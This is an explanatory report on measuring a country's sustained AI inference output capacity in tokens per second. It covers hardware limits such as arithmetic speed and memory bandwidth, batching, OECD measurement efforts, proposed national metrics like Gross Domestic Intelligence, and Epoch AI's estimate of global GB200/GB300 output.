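# Measuring a country's sustained AI output capacity

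## How chips and electricity become AI output

A country's sustained AI output capacity is the amount of output that AI models running on its computers can deliver per second or per day, at a stated quality, for as long as the machines keep running. Chips and electricity are inputs that put only a loose limit on this output, because the same chip can produce very different amounts of text depending on the model it runs, the length of the requests and how quickly each user expects an answer. Many comparisons between countries use the number of AI chips or the megawatts of electricity that data centres draw, which are easier to measure.

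### Tokens, training and inference

Language models process text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Different models split the same text differently, so their token counts are only roughly comparable.

AI uses computing power mainly for training and inference. In training, developers pass a huge body of data through a model to adjust its weights, the numbers (a trillion of them in some models) that turn an input into an output. Inference means running the finished model on new input to get an answer. One training run takes far more computation than one answer, but developers train a model only a few times, while every use of it requires inference. Over a model's life, inference therefore usually takes more computing than training. *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development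 (OECD), makes the same point.

Inference runs in two stages. In prefill, the chips process every token of the user's request in parallel. In decode, they generate the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. The KV cache links the two stages. It stores intermediate results ("keys" and "values") for every token so far, so the chips don't have to recompute the whole text at each step. The cache grows with the length of the text. The research group Epoch AI calculates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that a request of 8,000 tokens to Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, fills about 280 megabytes of cache.

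### What limits a chip

Analysts usually rate an AI chip by its FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (in practice, mostly multiplications and additions) it can perform per second. Memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can move data between its memory and its processing units, gets less attention but often matters more for inference. Nvidia's H100, a common reference point for AI hardware, has 80 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, according to *AI Chips for LLM Inference* by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. At that rate, reading the entire memory once takes about 24 milliseconds. If every new token required such a read, a single user could get at most about 42 tokens per second, no matter how fast the chip did arithmetic.

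During prefill, the chips fetch each weight once and use it on thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed limits throughput. During decode, they fetch the weights again for every new token and do little arithmetic with them each time, so memory bandwidth is usually the limit.

Operators get around the decode problem by batching, which means serving many users in the same step. The chips then read the weights once for everybody, and only the KV caches are separate. Epoch AI's theoretical figures for one rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 show how much this helps. Suppose each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. Over the 1,000 decode steps, reading the weights takes 868 milliseconds in total, whether one person is waiting or five hundred. Each user's cache adds about half a millisecond. The arithmetic, which can run at the same time as the reading, takes 1.5 milliseconds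 per user, and from about 870 users onwards it takes longer than the reading does. Those three numbers give the following:

| Users served at once | Time to write 1,000 tokens for each | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, whole rack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.87 s | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 s | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 1.3 s | 770 | 667,000 |
| 1,740 | 2.6 s | 380 | 667,000 |

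Going from one user to 870 multiplies the rack's output by nearly 600 and cuts each user's speed by a third. Beyond that, adding users doesn't raise total output and makes everyone wait longer. Real racks are much slower than this because chips also lose time to communicating with each other and to inefficient software. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs and found that effective bandwidth was about 30% of the rated figure. The trade-off between total output and speed per user remains after this correction, so a figure for total output is hard to interpret without the speed each user gets.

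### Adding up chips and power

Data centres hold many kinds of chip. To put them on one scale, analysts convert each chip into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match its arithmetic speed.

OpenAI is a useful case because it has disclosed its computing capacity in gigawatts for several years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) lists about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Over the same period, Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's computing capacity rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 386,000 and then to about 1.7 million. Power therefore rose between nine- and tenfold while computing capacity rose about 17-fold, so measuring only gigawatts would have missed a good part of the growth. The evidence is somewhat soft because Epoch AI modelled the chip figures partly from the power disclosures, and its 90% interval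 for the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents.

The H100-equivalent is similarly incomplete because it measures arithmetic speed but not memory. A rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips does 4-bit arithmetic 50% faster than a rack of the older GB200s and has about 50% more memory, but both racks have the same memory bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second. The faster arithmetic therefore does very little to speed up a job limited by bandwidth.

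### Why governments began to count

Governments came to the subject through their national AI strategies. By the time the OECD began to look at computing, it had catalogued over 300 AI policy initiatives in 60 countries, and many countries had written their plans without fully checking whether they had the machines to carry them out. Meanwhile, the computation used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, according to an OpenAI calculation that the OECD cites. The OECD worried about "compute divides" between advanced and emerging economies and, within a country, between companies that could afford to train large models and universities that could not.

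The closest thing to a national count was the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers that dates from 1993. In November 2022, China had 32% of the machines on the list and the United States had 25%, but the United States had 44% of the total measured performance, Japan 13% and China 11%. Both sets of shares are poor guides to AI capacity because owners submit their machines voluntarily and the list ranks machines by how fast they solve linear equations, which is a scientific workload.

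The OECD therefore set up a task force. *Computation as a National Resource*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the plan at its launch. Keith Strier, a vice president at Nvidia, would lead around 30 policy makers, researchers, hardware experts and data centre operators. They would first develop a framework for benchmarking national and regional computing resources, and then survey each country, focusing on government agencies and national AI clouds. The survey would omit military systems, edge devices (phones and other equipment in users' hands) and commercial services. Leaving out commercial services is a major omission because so much AI computing takes place in commercial clouds. The item also noted that companies selling processors gain when governments decide they need more of them. Nvidia is one such company, so Strier had a potential conflict of interest,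 though he later shared the chair with Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic and Tamsin Heath of the British government.

The OECD's blueprint, published in February 2023, found that no country had enough data on its AI compute capacity, or a targeted plan for it. ("Compute" means computing resources.) The report does not estimate any country's AI capacity. It drew on a survey of people with knowledge of AI compute, which 118 of them completed. Of these, 27% said they measured their AI compute capacity and another 22% said they used some metrics irregularly. The rest had no measurements or did not know. If the organisations closest to the hardware mostly lack regular figures, a statistical office has little data from which to calculate a national total.

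What the blueprint offers is a list of things a government should find out, under three dimensions:

- **Capacity** is the availability and use of compute, now and in future: how much there is, and how much the country needs.
- **Effectiveness** covers whether a country can put its machines to good use. It takes in skilled people, laws and policy, research, and the cost and terms of access.
- **Resilience** covers security, sovereignty (where the hardware stands, who owns it and whose laws apply) and environmental sustainability.

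An output rate belongs under capacity, although effectiveness bears on it too, since badly configured hardware produces less.

### The obstacles to measurement

The OECD group defined AI compute as one or more layers of hardware and software that support specialised AI work efficiently, and concluded that no single measure could cover such a mixture. It also pointed out a problem with adding up the speeds of separate supercomputers. Ten small ones cannot do the job of one large one with the same total speed, because a single workload cannot run across all ten. This matters a lot for training a large model, but much less for inference, where separate users' requests can go to separate machines. In that respect, output is easier to total than training capacity.

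It can be unclear which country a machine belongs to. A foreign company may own a data centre on a country's soil, and the country's own firms may rent computing capacity abroad. Some supercomputers are joint projects of several states. The OECD let governments decide what counts as domestic.

It was also hard to separate AI from other computing. The report cites Google's finding that machine learning accounted for less than 15% of the company's energy use in 2019–21. An unnamed cloud provider estimated that its business customers spent 7–10% of their computing budgets on AI, split about equally between training and inference. These figures are old. The problem has shrunk where whole buildings are filled with specialised AI chips, but it remains for mixed facilities and older hardware.

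Commercial secrecy seems to be the hardest obstacle to overcome. A handful of hardware, software and cloud companies hold most of the relevant data, and some treat national and customer-level figures as proprietary. Agreeing on better definitions would not change that. A later OECD working paper, written with researchers from Oxford University Innovation, tries to work around the problem for one part of the market. According to The Living Library, it estimates where public cloud compute for AI is physically located around the world. The blueprint's remaining difficulty is that standard job classifications do not distinguish specialists in AI compute from other software and hardware workers, which makes the effectiveness dimension hard to measure as well.

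### What the growth of inference changed

The OECD observed in its gap analysis that most data on AI compute concerned training. This is understandable, because a training run is a large, discrete event, and researchers can often estimate its size from what the developer publishes. But a list of training runs doesn't show how many copies of a model are in service, or where. A country can also get plenty of output from an open model that somebody else trained, and not appear on the list.

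Counting chips avoids this problem but introduces others. For example, only some chips serve users. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between inference and R&D in 2025, after devoting a larger share to R&D in 2024. Two countries with equal stocks of chips could therefore differ widely in output because one used more of its chips for training.

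Long, many-step tasks by AI agents (programs that use a model to do a job such as coding with little supervision) now dominate inference traffic, according to *AgentX*, a report for SemiAnalysis by Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026). These tasks have very long inputs, which reduce how much output a chip can produce. Epoch AI's estimate of what the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce falls 40-fold when the assumed input per request grows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

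Newer chips have also improved unevenly, with memory gaining faster than arithmetic. Epoch AI puts the combined memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 at 70 million terabytes per second, growing 4.1-fold a year, and treats it as a rough proxy for the world's capacity to serve models. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Jason Li of Epoch AI (2026) sets out an index that compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Li combined this index with sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity for agent-style inference had grown 4.6-fold, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity had grown only 2.6-fold. On those numbers, anyone tracking H100-equivalents would have missed close to half of the increase.

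It is less clear how large the gap will be in other years. In May 2026 Epoch AI used its own model of inference to project that capacity would grow 3.4-fold a year, the same rate as its figure for arithmetic, with minimal difference between short and long requests. The projection extends longer trends for a fixed AI model and assumes that arithmetic, the slower-growing input, eventually becomes the limit, whereas Li's figure covers a single year.

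## Definitions of a country's AI output capacity

Epoch AI's 3.4-fold growth rate and Li's 4.6-fold rate both describe inference capacity, but they cover different periods and different kinds of work. Comparisons between countries have the same problem, because analysts have not agreed on what a country's capacity is. A measurable definition has to specify whether capacity is a stock or a rate, whether it is a peak or a level the machines can sustain, whether it counts potential or actual output, how good the output must be, and which machines belong to the country.

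### Stocks, rates and quality

Some measures of AI strength count what a country has at a given time. Morgan Stanley analysts have suggested that investors may come to judge countries by their "Gross Domestic Intelligence" (GDI), which Digital Today describes as a country's holdings of AI infrastructure such as GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), network equipment and data centres. An output rate instead measures how many tokens per second the chips produce while they run.

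*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) makes a similar distinction for computation, proposing that governments cap both the total operations used to train a model, in FLOP, and the "inference compute rate" of a running model, in FLOP/s. The rate is the computation used to produce the next output divided by the time between outputs. For a model that runs steadily, it roughly equals the speed of the chips it runs on. This is closer to an output rate, but it still measures computation. At the cap Aguirre suggests, 10²⁰ FLOP/s, a small model would produce far more text than a large one.

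Peak rates can mislead because chips spend part of their time waiting for memory, storage, the network or badly scheduled software. *The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, therefore treats sustained output as more important to national competition than peak chip speed.

Capacity also differs from production, which gross domestic product (GDP) measures at market prices. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026) summarises work by Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey, who put spending on AI computing at roughly $250 billion a year. GDP includes that spending, but the spending figure doesn't reflect how much more computing each dollar buys as chips become more efficient.

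The number of tokens served also measures production, in physical units. Google recently reported 1.2 billion tokens per second across its services. Epoch AI thinks this very likely includes input as well as output, and that at eight input tokens for each output token, about 130 million per second would be output. Neither figure shows how much Google's chips could have produced if demand had been higher.

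To account for quality, a definition needs a reference model, the model analysts assume the chips are running. It also needs a workload profile, such as 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and a speed floor, the minimum number of tokens per second that each user must get. The speed floor can greatly affect measured output. In SemiAnalysis' tests of Nvidia's GB200 on the Kimi models, output per chip fell about twelvefold as the speed each user received rose from 64 to 141 tokens per second.

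### A formula and a worked example

The following formula puts these choices together. It is a synthesis, with no single source behind it:

> Output rate = sum over chip types of (number installed × share available × inference share × tokens per second per chip)

The last term holds for a stated reference model, workload profile and speed floor. The share available is the fraction of chips in working order at a given time. The inference share is the fraction that serves users rather than training and experiments. The chips also cannot draw more power than the grid can deliver.

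A hypothetical country has 100,000 newer chips and 200,000 older ones. Each newer chip produces 5,000 tokens per second and draws 1.5 kilowatts, while each older chip produces 1,000 tokens per second and draws 1 kilowatt. The newer chips' rate is realistic for current hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6* lists 4,594 tokens per second for each GB200 and 5,601 for each GB300, with 8,000 input tokens, 1,000 output tokens and 50 tokens per second for each user.

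If every chip served users, the newer chips would produce 500 million tokens per second and the older ones 200 million. If 90% of the chips are available and 60% of those serve users, the country produces 700 million × 0.9 × 0.6, or 378 million tokens per second.

Running all 300,000 chips takes 350 megawatts. Suppose the grid can deliver only 250 megawatts. The newer chips produce 3.3 tokens per joule and the older ones 1, so it makes sense to power the newer chips first. They take 150 megawatts, and the other 100 megawatts can run half of the older chips. Output is then (500 million + 100 million) × 0.9 × 0.6, or 324 million tokens per second. The 29% power shortage therefore reduces output by only 14%.

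This calculation reserves power even for chips that are out of service. If operators could switch that power to working chips, the rate would rise to 339 million. Cooling and other overheads lower the rate. According to Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, specialised AI data centres need an average of 1.14 megawatts for every megawatt that reaches the computing equipment.

| Case | Million tokens per second |
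| --- | --- |
| Enough power for every chip | 378 |
| 250 MW, newer chips first | 324 |
| 250 MW, newer chips first, after overheads | 307 |
| 250 MW, older chips first | 198 |

The rate also depends on which chips make up the inference share. The rate of 378 million applies if 60% of each type of chip serves users. If the country trained only on older chips, all 100,000 newer chips and 80,000 older ones could serve users. That is still 60% of its chips, but with enough power the rate would be 522 million.

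Epoch AI's estimate for all the world's GB200 and GB300 chips fits the same formula. The reference model is Kimi K2.6, the speed floor is 35 tokens per second, and both shares are 100%. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input, the result is 20 billion output tokens per second. If only half of the chips served users, about the share Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI in 2025, the result would be 10 billion.

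### Which chips belong to the country

The sum can run over the chips that stand in the country, the chips that its companies and government own, or the chips that its people and firms use. The OECD left this choice to governments, and it can change the answer a lot. Suppose a foreign company owns 40,000 of the newer chips in the hypothetical country and uses them only for customers abroad. Meanwhile, local firms rent 60,000 newer chips in other countries. With enough power and the same shares as before, the three bases give:

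| National basis | Chips counted | Million tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location | 100,000 newer, 200,000 older | 378 |
| Ownership | 60,000 newer, 200,000 older | 270 |
| Use | 120,000 newer, 200,000 older | 432 |

Location matters most for electricity, local law and physical security. Clancy and Naugle recount that on 1 March 2026 Iran deliberately attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged another in Bahrain. A count by ownership would treat this capacity as American, but the outages were regional. Ownership is a better guide to who decides what the chips do, and use is a better guide to what an economy gets out of AI. Use is probably the hardest of the three to observe, since cloud companies rarely publish who rents what.

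Whichever basis analysts choose, they have to use it for every country. If they counted the United States by ownership and the United Arab Emirates by location, Amazon's chips in the Emirates would be included in both totals.

Clancy and Naugle also propose measuring independence as the computing capacity that a nation controls itself divided by all the capacity behind its national power, including what it gets from abroad. If ownership amounts to control, the hypothetical country scores 270/432, or about 0.63. A stricter definition of control would lower the score. Clancy and Naugle compare AI to air power and regard a country that cannot design and build its own aircraft as dependent on whoever sells them.

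### Gross Domestic Intelligence

In November 2025 a group at Stanford University proposed a national measure with electricity built in. Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues, in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, use the same name as Morgan Stanley but mean a country's total "intelligence output", by analogy with GDP:

> GDI = intelligence per watt × min(power available, power the chips can draw)

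Intelligence per watt is the amount of useful model behaviour per unit of power. Power available is the electricity that the country can deliver to AI computing at the point of use. The last term is the electricity that all installed chips would draw at full load. Only the smaller of the two power figures counts, because AI output requires both chips and the power to run them.

Dunnmon and colleagues argue that chips set this minimum in China and power sets it in the United States. China can keep adding power plants, but export controls keep it from buying or making enough advanced chips. They cite public American estimates that Huawei would make only a few hundred thousand advanced AI chips in 2025. The United States has the chips but struggles to connect data centres to the grid. Local opposition and worries about electricity prices have led developers to cancel $18 billion of projects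 and delay another $46 billion. CSIS likewise calls power the binding constraint on American AI.

This seems a plausible description of what limits growth in each country. It is less clear that the United States is already short of power in the formula's sense, meaning that it has chips it can't fully run. Dunnmon and colleagues give neither power figure for either country. Cancelled projects are evidence that new data centres will have trouble getting electricity, but they don't show that installed chips are idle.

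The amount of power available also depends on what "sustained" means. Dunnmon and colleagues cite an estimate that the American grid could take nearly 100 gigawatts of additional data centres if they cut their power use slightly for about 200 hours a year, or about 2% of the time. Most of that power would count only if the definition allowed brief dips in output.

### The units of intelligence per watt

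GDI takes its measure of efficiency from *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), which tested small models on hardware ranging from an iPhone and a desktop Mac to data-centre chips. The paper defines intelligence per watt as average accuracy divided by average power. Accuracy is a share of questions and has no unit, so multiplying intelligence per watt by a country's power cancels the watts and leaves a number with no unit of time. GDI as written is therefore not a rate. In effect, it is the number of machines that the power can run multiplied by their share of correct answers, so a machine that needs a minute for each answer scores the same as one that needs a second, if their power and accuracy are equal.

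Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report accuracy per joule, which would solve the problem. This measure divides accuracy by the energy used per question (power multiplied by time). A watt is one joule per second, so multiplying accuracy per joule by watts gives correct answers per second.

The two metrics can rank hardware in opposite orders. Saad-Falcon and colleagues write that relative rankings hold across their metrics, but one of their own tests is an exception. They ran the model MiniMax-M2.5 on 80 tasks in a computer terminal, both on Apple's M4 Max, a chip for high-end Macs, and on a server with eight H100s. Scaling their results up to 250 megawatts gives:

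| | Apple M4 Max | Eight H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 37.5% | 39.7% |
| Power | 295 W | 1,151 W |
| Time per task | 22.3 s | 2.0 s |
| Accuracy per watt × 250 MW | 318,000 | 86,000 |
| Accuracy per joule × 250 MW | 14,000 per second | 43,000 per second |

A country that followed the GDI formula would choose the Macs and get a third as many correct answers per second. Eighty tasks is a small sample, but the reversal comes mainly from the elevenfold difference in speed, which is too large to be noise.

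Dunnmon and colleagues say that in practice they care about intelligence per watt at a fixed response time. That would correct the formula's units, because dividing everything by the same number of seconds turns it into a rate, but the published measurements don't hold response time fixed. CSIS's "Watt's Law" has the right units because it multiplies available power by system-wide efficiency, measured in tokens per joule. But it has no reference model, so a country could raise its score just by switching to a smaller model.

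GDI also applies one efficiency figure to a whole country. In the hypothetical country, the average is 2 tokens per joule. With 250 megawatts and the same shares as before, that average gives 270 million tokens per second, whereas running the efficient chips first gives 324 million. Real data centres differ by at least as much. According to figures Clancy and Naugle take from Epoch AI, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has about 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and Google's site in Pryor, Oklahoma, has about 320.

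A national minimum also assumes that power can reach any chip in the country. Suppose half of the 350 megawatts of chips were in a region with 200 megawatts of available power and half were in a region with 50. The country would have 250 megawatts of power, but its chips could use only 225.

### Laptops as national capacity

Dunnmon and colleagues claim that the United States could immediately add 30–40% to its inference capacity by using computers that people already own. They estimate that the country has 70–80 million PCs and Macs with AI hardware: about 40 million Macs with Apple's own chips, 20–25 million PCs with Nvidia's RTX graphics chips and 10–15 million other "AI PCs". They assume that each device performs 150 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and that each of 14 million data-centre chips performs 2,000 trillion. At those speeds, 70 million devices could together perform 37.5%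 as many operations per second as the data-centre chips.

This ratio doesn't account for availability. A laptop is often closed, running on battery or busy with something else. If the devices were available 10% of the time and the data centres 90% of the time, the addition would shrink from 37.5% to about 4%. The 10% figure is only an illustration, since Dunnmon and colleagues don't estimate availability.

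Arithmetic speed also overstates how fast a device can write an answer for a single user. Dunnmon and colleagues' example of a local model is GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that uses 3.6 billion of its weights for each token. At two operations per weight, 150 trillion operations per second would be enough for about 20,800 tokens per second. But when a device serves one user, it has to read those weights from memory again for every token. At 4 bits per weight, they take up 1.8 gigabytes, and the M4 Max, with a bandwidth of 546 gigabytes per second, could read them only about 300 times a second. The speed implied by the arithmetic rating is therefore almost 70 times too high.

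Data centres avoid this by batching. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues increased the batch size from 1 to 64 requests on Nvidia's B200, correct answers per joule rose 11- to 20-fold. They point out that a device with a single user cannot batch requests from different people, though it could in principle combine requests from several applications.

It seems better to report idle consumer devices on a separate line, as a reserve, than to add them to data-centre chips at their full rating. There is a reasonable case for counting them as sustained capacity, since the chips exist, they have power, and an agent could work on them overnight. The formula can include them as one more chip type, with a low share available and a small reference model. But a laptop's spare time doesn't help anyone except its owner unless the owner lets other people use it, so a national total that includes these devices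 overstates the capacity the country could use for a given job.

Dunnmon and colleagues also estimate that local devices would raise GDI two- to fourfold for single-turn chat and reasoning queries. For this estimate, they use a definition from a footnote instead of the GDI formula, treating GDI as a rate proportional to the number of queries answered in a given time. They then compare two systems. In the first, data centres answer every query with Qwen3-235B, a large open model that uses 22 billion weights per token. In the second, a router (a program that picks a model for each query) sends easy queries to GPT-OSS-20B on people's own devices, at about a sixth of the computation. With a router that is 80% accurate, throughput rises 3.2-fold.

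Most of that gain comes from the smaller model, not the laptops. If the data centres handled every query themselves and used GPT-OSS-20B for the easy ones, the same assumptions would give a 2.5-fold gain. Saad-Falcon and colleagues likewise attribute their own simulated savings mainly to smaller models rather than more efficient hardware.

The estimate also uses an optimistic figure for the share of queries that small models can handle. Saad-Falcon and colleagues got this figure, 88.7%, by sending each query to whichever of more than 20 small models did best on it. GPT-OSS-20B alone averaged 66.7%, and using that number instead reduces the gain from 3.2-fold to 2.1-fold.

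### Operational and delivered compute

Clancy and Naugle's model of AI sovereignty explicitly discounts hardware that is idle or runs below its rated speed. The model multiplies a nation's total computing speed in zettaFLOPS (10²¹ FLOP/s) by the share used for inference or training. It then applies an uptime factor of 40% for inference and 80% for training to get "operational compute". "Delivered compute" is lower than operational compute because memory speeds have not kept pace with arithmetic speeds.

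For example, Clancy and Naugle put the capacity of Alibaba's Zhangbei data centre in Hebei, China, at 168,128 H100-equivalents, or 0.67 zettaFLOPS. They say training has recently needed nearly 70% of AI data-centre capacity, which leaves about 30% for inference, or 0.20 zettaFLOPS at Zhangbei. The uptime factor reduces this to 0.08 zettaFLOPS.

The next step, adjusting for the difference between theoretical and delivered compute, is unclear. Clancy and Naugle write that this difference may range from 1% to 30%, and they assume "a parameter of 10%". If 10% is the share lost, the 0.4 petaFLOPS of operational compute in their own example should fall to 0.36. If it is the share delivered, the result should be 0.04. They leave the figure at 0.4, and the same figure appears in a conference version of the supplement, *AI Sovereignty and National Power*. For Zhangbei, the two readings give 0.073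 and 0.008 zettaFLOPS. The first reading is more natural, but a 10% loss looks too small for inference. In Epoch AI's fit to benchmark runs, chips reached only about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and an even smaller share of their rated bandwidth.

Clancy and Naugle take the 40% uptime factor from a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report on how much energy data centres use. Counting a server with nothing to do as idle makes sense for measuring energy use but not capacity, because a server that idles at night while its users sleep could have answered more requests. Replacing the hypothetical country's 90% availability with 40% would lower its rate from 378 million to 168 million tokens per second without any change to the machines. The lower number is defensible as a forecast of production, meaning what users will receive over a year, rather than as a measure of capacity, since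 companies install enough chips for the busiest hours and cannot keep them all busy at other times.

Clancy and Naugle checked their method only for training, by comparing the training times they calculated for notable models with the reported times. The ratios ranged from 0.69 to 1.76, with a median of 0.96. This is decent agreement for a rough model, but the comparison doesn't test the 40% figure for inference.

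Two analysts with the same list of chips could start with capacity figures that differ by a factor of two, because sources rate the same chip differently. Clancy and Naugle rate an H100 at 4 petaFLOPS, while Dunnmon and colleagues use about half that. The likely reason is that Nvidia's higher figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero.

Clancy and Naugle measure quality separately from zettaFLOPS, by counting how many frontier models a nation has in the newest generation, in the last three generations and overall. This avoids having to decide how many weak answers equal a strong one, but it leaves capacity measured in arithmetic operations rather than output. To get an output rate, an analyst still has to divide that figure by the operations the reference model needs per token, then check whether memory limits the chips' speed before arithmetic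 does.

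## Calculations of tokens per second from installed chips

Analysts can estimate a chip's tokens per second without running it. They calculate how much arithmetic and data movement each request needs, then divide by the chip's rated speeds. Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate does this for a large part of the world's AI hardware and is the source of the figure of 20 billion output tokens per second for short requests. It appeared in Gradient Updates, Epoch AI's series for more informal work, which gives only the authors' views.

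### The setting

Epoch AI assumed that every GB200 and GB300 chip sold by the end of 2025 was running Kimi K2.6, at that time the most capable open model on its index of model ability. Nvidia had sold about 27,000 racks of GB200s and 21,000 racks of GB300s, with 72 chips in each. Together they made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power in FLOP/s. The calculation uses these inputs:

| | GB200 rack | GB300 rack |
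| --- | --- | --- |
| 4-bit arithmetic, operations per second | 720 quadrillion | 1,080 quadrillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 576 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
| Memory | 13.4 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Racks sold | 27,000 | 21,000 |

Every user must get at least 35 tokens per second, including the time waiting for the answer to start. That was about the speed of Kimi K2.6 on its developer's own service, and commercial models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran at 30 to 60 tokens per second.

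The article uses three workload profiles, each with 1,000 tokens of output. An input of 8,000 tokens represents general use; the average on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, is about 6,000. An input of 25,000 tokens is typical of coding agents, and one of 128,000 represents a long agent session. Epoch AI treats each request as a single exchange, so the chips must process the whole input from scratch.

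### Why arithmetic limits prefill and memory limits decode

For both stages of inference, Epoch AI uses the same rule:

> Time = the larger of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)

It takes the larger of the two times rather than their sum because chips can fetch the weights for the next layer while they are calculating the current one. Often one time is so much longer than the other that the choice makes little difference.

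Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 32 billion of its trillion weights for any one token. Each of those weights requires one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes 64 billion operations. An input of 8,000 tokens takes 512 trillion operations, which a GB200 rack can do in about 0.7 milliseconds. Attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the tokens before it, brings the total to about 1 millisecond per user.

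The chips also have to move data during prefill. Different tokens use different weights, so with many users the rack reads all trillion of them. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes, and reading them once takes 0.87 milliseconds. Writing each user's 280-megabyte KV cache to memory adds 0.0005 milliseconds. With 100 users, the data movement takes about 0.9 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 100, more than 100 times as long, so arithmetic limits the speed of prefill.

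In one decode step for 100 users, reading the weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds and reading the users' caches takes about 0.05, for a total of about 0.92. Each cache holds about 8,500 tokens on average while the model writes the answer. The arithmetic for the step takes at most 0.05 milliseconds.

Kimi K2.6 needs so little time for the caches because it stores them in compressed form, using a design called multi-head latent attention. Working directly on the compressed cache roughly triples or quadruples the arithmetic operations for attention during decode, but this is worthwhile when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle.

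### Chunked prefill and the limit of 870 users

A rack that finished prefill before starting decode would leave its memory connections mostly idle during the first stage and its arithmetic units mostly idle during the second. Chunked prefill avoids this by splitting new requests into pieces and processing them alongside the decode steps of earlier requests. For a batch of B users, the time for a full cycle, in milliseconds, becomes:

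> Cycle time = the larger of (1.0B + 0.5B) and (869 + 0.5B)

The first expression covers arithmetic for prefill and decode, and the second covers data movement. They are equal at about 870 users, where a cycle takes 1.3 seconds. If the rack did the two stages one after the other, the cycle would take about 2.2 seconds, so chunking raises output by two thirds.

Beyond 870 users, the rack's output stays at 667,000 tokens per second because its chips can't do arithmetic any faster. Two thirds of that arithmetic goes into processing input, so the maximum output rate depends largely on the length of the requests.

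The 0.5 milliseconds of decode arithmetic is somewhat uncertain. Epoch AI gives 0.3 milliseconds where it derives the number and 0.5 where it adds up the cycle. With 0.3, output would stop rising at about 1,090 users and 770,000 tokens per second. This difference is small compared with the others in the calculation.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of each reading of the weights. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in one pass. It keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects, replaces that one with its own choice, and continues from there. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a formula for the average number of tokens gained per pass:

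> Tokens per pass = (1 − a^g) ÷ (1 − a)

Here a is the chance that the large model accepts a guess and g is the number of guesses. Erdil found acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of models from Meta's Llama family. At a rate of 0.8, four guesses yield about 3 tokens per pass on average. Epoch AI assumes that the technique triples decode throughput at a fixed batch size. The gain for a whole request is smaller, a factor of 1.6 to 2, because the technique does not speed up prefill.

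Speculative decoding doesn't raise a rack's output once arithmetic is the limit, because the large model still has to process every guess. It mainly lets the rack approach its maximum output with fewer users. Epoch AI's figure for a GB200 rack with both speculative decoding and chunked prefill, given as 610,000 tokens per second in one place and 640,000 in another, is therefore no higher than the 667,000 from the simple formula. It is slightly lower because the full calculation allows for attention steps that chunked prefill can't overlap neatly.

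### Calibration against benchmark runs

Epoch AI corrected the rated speeds using 111 benchmark runs from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis' public collection of inference tests. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core architecture as K2.6. Epoch AI chose the corrections that best matched the time to the first token and the time per token after that. The best fit had efficiencies of 65% for arithmetic and 30% for bandwidth, plus a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. Epoch AI fitted the medians so that a few badly configured runs wouldn't distort the result.

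These corrections reduce the output of a GB200 rack to about 400,000 tokens per second. Almost all of the reduction comes from the arithmetic correction, since 65% of 640,000 is 416,000. The other two corrections mostly change how many users the rack needs. A delay of 5 milliseconds per step adds five seconds to an answer of 1,000 steps, and serving many more users at once makes up for that. At exactly 35 tokens per second per user, 400,000 tokens per second corresponds to about 11,400 users, whose caches would fit easily in the rack's memory.

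The calibration's main weakness is that it extrapolates. Before correction, the model overestimated the benchmark results fivefold on average, yet the correction to the headline figure is only 1.6-fold. Epoch AI explains that the overestimate was smaller in high-throughput runs. But even the largest of those runs used much less hardware than a full rack, so the estimate depends on the assumption that efficiency doesn't fall at a scale the data don't cover.

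SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* reports a measurement in a setting fairly close to Epoch AI's, with 36 tokens per second for each user and the same ratio of input to output. Its figure of 12,576 tokens per second for each GB200 is more than double Epoch AI's figure of about 5,600 per chip (400,000 per rack), but it includes input tokens, as another row of the same results shows. In that row, 64 users received 29.3 tokens per second each, or 1,875 from the whole system, while the table lists 4,021 for each chip.

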